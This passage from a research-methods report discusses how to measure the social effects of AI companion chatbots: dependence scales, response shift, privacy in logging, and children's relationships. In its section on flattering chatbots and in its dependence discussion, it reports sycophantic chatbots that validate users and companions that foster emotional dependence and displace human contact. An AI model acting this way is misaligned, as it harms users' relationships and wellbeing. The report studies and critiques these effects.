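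Broad well-being scores can hide differences between their parts. Zhang and colleagues combined six statements, including ones about loneliness, belonging and support. Average agreement was 0.68 points lower in the second survey for belonging to a community, but only 0.26 points lower for having supportive people. Some of each difference may reflect who returned to the study, but the contrast is a reason for researchers to publish the results for each statement as well as the total.

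### Dependence

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* measured dependence among 666 users in China. Participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with higher scores meaning greater dependence. The scale has no clinical threshold.

| Statement | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|
| "tried to reduce my use of my AI companion but have not succeeded" | Loss of control |
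| "When I cannot use my AI companion, I feel irritable or anxious" | Distress without the companion |
| "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person" | Feeling understood |
| "Sometimes I prioritize interacting with my AI companion over communicating with real people" | Displacement |

The dependence score includes feeling understood, which could equally be counted as a benefit. In the Chinese sample, people who reported losing control also tended to report feeling understood, which gave the researchers a statistical reason to combine the answers. But a change to the chatbot would not necessarily affect both. A warmer version might make users feel better understood without weakening their control, and their dependence scores would still rise.

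Another questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates reliance on a chatbot for tasks from reliance on it as a companion, with six statements for each, rated from 1 to 6. One of the companionship statements, listed in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), is "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others". A single rating therefore covers both a benefit and a possible harm. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, warn that little evidence links high scores to worse lives, so treating dependence as harmful in itself would be premature. Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and missed work are clearer warning signs.

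People who have never used a chatbot can't say how much they depend on one. Fang and colleagues took their first measurement after a week of use, so their baseline included any dependence that formed in that week. A trial with a group that doesn't use chatbots needs some questions that apply to any pastime, such as whether it keeps people up at night. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an ordinary habit for a danger specific to companions.

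### Flattering chatbots and satisfaction with other people

Users' satisfaction with a companion is a poor measure of its safety, because a chatbot can please people while making their other relationships less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act either as a sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's views, or as a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They then removed validating language from the neutral replies.

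| Study | People | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support people want | 228 | A close person or an AI | People valued emotional support (0.77 SD), recognition of their strengths (0.64) and certainty (0.29) more from a person |
| Support after one conversation | 391 | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (0.54 SD), recognition (0.73) and certainty (0.39) |
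| Expectations after one conversation | 592 | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Users expected to need more effort to be understood by a confidant (0.18 SD) and felt more that they had already talked enough (0.26) |
| Three weeks of conversations | 1,364 | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | Users of sycophantic AI were less satisfied with real-world social interactions than users of neutral AI (0.20 SD) |
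| Choice of chatbot | 500 | Everyone tried all three styles | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

In the three-week trial, people in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a difference of 0.20 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD, estimated from the group sizes. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.19 SD smaller than in the neutral group.

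After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more helpful and felt better than people who used the neutral one. A company that relied on these ratings would have chosen the version whose users were less satisfied with other people. In the choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic chatbot often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

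Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants in both groups felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This difference statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could explain the link. In another experiment with 1,099 people, they tested one alternative, that flattery turns users against the people they are in conflict with. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

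The satisfaction result compares two chatbots, so it does not show whether either made people more or less satisfied than having no chatbot. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, although the researchers had registered it in advance. They found no significant difference in time spent with others (−0.03 SD) or in how well people felt others understood them (−0.08 SD). They chose topics in which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect might be smaller in everyday chats. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations, and a companion with a memory might have a larger effect. Three weeks is too short to show whether the dissatisfaction would grow or fade.

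User ratings can also make a good product look bad. A companion that keeps urging a shy man to ring his brother may irritate him and still improve his life.

### Time, friendship and conflict

Time with people is the most direct measure of displacement, but the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that satisfaction can change even when time with people does not. More time with people is also not always better, since someone who leaves a bullying partner may spend more evenings alone and be better off.

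Fang and colleagues used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers contact with family and friends and is scored from 0 to 5. This kind of scale can detect a shrinking social circle but may miss changes within it. If a user loses his closest friend and gains two acquaintances, he will know more people than before. Researchers could also ask whom he would tell about bad news, and whether that person would turn to him in return.

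Skill in handling conflict is hard to measure by questionnaire, because people who argue badly may not know it. Researchers could instead record pairs of friends or partners discussing a real disagreement, once before the trial and again a year later. Observers who don't know which pairs include someone using an AI companion could score whether each person listens, admits a mistake and suggests a way forward. This tests the skill directly, although the setting is artificial and people may behave better than usual.

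### When people's standards change

The same answer to a survey question can mean something different after months with an AI companion. Health researchers call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to reduce dogmatism, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. The study's researchers suspected that participants had started to judge themselves by a stricter standard.

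Companion users may start to judge other people more strictly. In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), an interview study of Chinese women with AI boyfriends, one participant said she had developed "a more idealized image of what a partner should be". Some users in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said their AI relationships were one-sided and let them focus on their own needs. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Interviews can't show how common such changes are. Higher standards might also help someone leave a neglectful partner.

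Researchers can look for a shift by asking people to rate their earlier situation again. For example, a man rates his satisfaction with his friends as 6 out of 7 before he gets a companion, and as 5 six months later. Asked to judge the starting point by his present standards, he now gives it a 5:

apparent change = 5 − 6 = −1

change by present standards = 5 − 5 = 0

This suggests that his standards have risen while his friendships have stayed the same, though he may be misremembering. He has been harmed if he now enjoys evenings with his friends less, even if they behave exactly as before, but not if he only rates the friendships more harshly on questionnaires. Asking him about particular events, such as whether he enjoyed the last evening out and would accept another invitation, can help distinguish these cases.

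Standards can also fall. Someone who has spent a year talking mainly to a chatbot may expect less from people, and so report that she is satisfied with very little company. Random assignment does not remove either problem, because the companion may change standards only in the group that uses it.

Researchers have no standard correction for response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* cites a review in which 96 of 101 health studies detected a shift, but fewer studies have estimated how large such shifts are. Shifts can also distort results in either direction. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which changed standards made treatment look less effective than it was, and a study of 320 adolescents in which the distortion went the other way.

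### Checking what people report

App logs can show how long people chat and at what hour, which users may misremember, but the logs don't cover other apps or life away from the phone. In the two-week withdrawal experiment, participants' reports and their ChatGPT records gave different impressions of later use, so both together were more informative than either alone.

Full conversations reveal more but intrude further on privacy. OpenAI staff removed personal details from the conversations in the trial by Fang and colleagues before passing them to the MIT researchers. But an unusual illness or family dispute could still identify someone, and the relatives whom users discuss have not agreed to take part. For most questions, daily minutes and times of use would be enough. If researchers need to know the topics, software on the user's phone could count them without sending the messages anywhere.

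A contact diary asks people each evening whom they saw or called and for how long. It relies less on memory than a question about the past month, but people get tired of filling it in, and it might prompt them to phone someone. Keeping the diary for only one week every few months would limit both problems. Using initials or labels such as "friend" would protect the privacy of the people listed.

Friends can notice changes that users don't, such as more cancelled plans, but they can't see private feelings. Users who are asked to name a friend at the end of the study will probably pick someone who is still close, so researchers should ask for names at the start and contact the same people later, even if the friendships have ended. With the user's permission, researchers could ask about the friendship without mentioning the chatbot, since some users keep their companion secret.

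School and work records, like health records, cover people who stop answering surveys. Attendance and earnings matter in their own right, but they change slowly and may not show that someone who works full time has no friends. Grades are harder to interpret, since a pupil's homework may improve only because a chatbot helped write it. Health records miss people who never seek treatment. Any of these records can expose sensitive facts, so participants should be able to share one kind without the others.

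### Children and adolescents

Children are still learning how relationships work, so a study that measures only their mood could miss the most important effects. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI. Only about 5% of the research explored relationships and attachment.

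Evidence on AI toys is just as thin. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that University of Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies, all published before toys built on language models became common. The researchers watched 14 children and their parents play with an AI toy called Gabbo. The toy could not always tell parent from child, and when a child said it was time for the toy to sleep, it replied that it did not sleep. These observations show which kinds of play to study, but not whether such toys slow children's development.

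Shah and Murphy-Reuter emphasise the ability to empathise, see another person's perspective and repair relationships after conflict. The ages and tests below are a proposal for measuring these and related abilities, not an established standard.

| Age | Abilities to measure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Taking turns, pretend play, asking an adult for help | Observed play with a parent and another child |
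| 5 to 9 | Understanding another person's view, making up after a quarrel | A shared task with a classmate, and teachers' reports |
| 10 to 14 | Keeping friends, coping with being left out | Loneliness questions, and reports from friends and parents |
| 15 to 18 | Close and romantic relationships, making decisions, seeking help | Interviews, friends' reports and school attendance |

Studies should measure whether users ask other people for help, even when the users are young children. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a five-year-old who searched the house for a charger after an AI toy with a flat battery told him to find one. The toy did not suggest that he ask an adult.

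One of the Government Statistical Service's loneliness questions for ages 10 to 15 asks how often the child has "no one to talk to". A teenager who confides in Character.AI every night could answer "hardly ever", so researchers should ask separately about people and chatbots. Parents may notice that a child no longer invites friends home, and researchers can ask them about this without showing them the child's conversations.

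Tests should look for benefits too. Spichak reports that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot. A later test should check whether they also become more confident reading to people.

### Benefits that scales can miss

One user told Yuan and colleagues about practising with a chatbot before talking to a friend. If such practice works, the benefit should eventually show up away from the app. Researchers could have participants talk with a stranger before the trial and again a year later, and ask the stranger how easy the conversation was. They could also count how often participants start conversations or accept invitations. These measures might reveal a benefit before a loneliness scale did.

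A companion could also encourage someone to get help. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, software classified about 15% of the text chatbot's messages as suggesting social activities, but a suggestion helps only if the user acts on it. Researchers should record whether users talk to a doctor, a therapist or a friend about a serious problem. They should also record whether users cancel treatment, since *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier reports of people replacing their therapists with companions.

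For someone with no other company, the main benefit of an AI companion may be relief, even if it never leads to a friendship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes companions as particularly useful to isolated people, but warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness in people with little human support. A study of housebound users should therefore measure their mood during long evenings and sleepless nights, not only whether they make new friends.

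### Six outcomes to fix in advance

Researchers should preregister a short list of outcomes and exactly how they will score each one. The list below covers benefit, harm and displacement.

| Outcome | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Three-item scale and the direct question | Benefit or harm |
| Everyday mood | Prompts at random times for one week | Benefit or harm outside the chats |
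| Loss of control | Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, missed work or school | Harm |
| Time with people | One-week contact diary | Displacement |
| Close relationships | The user's ratings and those of a friend named at the start | Displacement or benefit |
| Confidence and help-seeking | A conversation with a stranger, and requests for help from people | Benefit |

Researchers should not combine these outcomes into one score, because a large improvement in mood could conceal the loss of a friend. Loneliness and time with people could be the two main outcomes, each with its own limit on acceptable harm. If users felt less lonely but their time with people fell beyond the limit, a company could not call its product safe. Severe crises are too rare to include among these outcomes and need separate monitoring.

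The study should report every outcome separately for isolated and well-connected users. Suppose a companion reduces loneliness by 0.15 SD in the isolated quarter of users and increases it by 0.05 SD in the rest. The average effect would be zero, even though the product helped one group and harmed the other. Researchers should measure isolation with a questionnaire that people complete before assignment, because the companion could change how many friends they have.

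It is not yet clear that isolated people respond differently. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the strength of people's social networks made no detectable difference to the effects on the main outcomes, though these did not include satisfaction with social interactions. Most trials are also too small to settle the question. A trial with 1,600 people per group, a quarter of them isolated, has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 SD among the isolated users. Recruiting equal numbers of isolated and well-connected people would lower the detectable effect to 0.14 SD without enlarging the trial.
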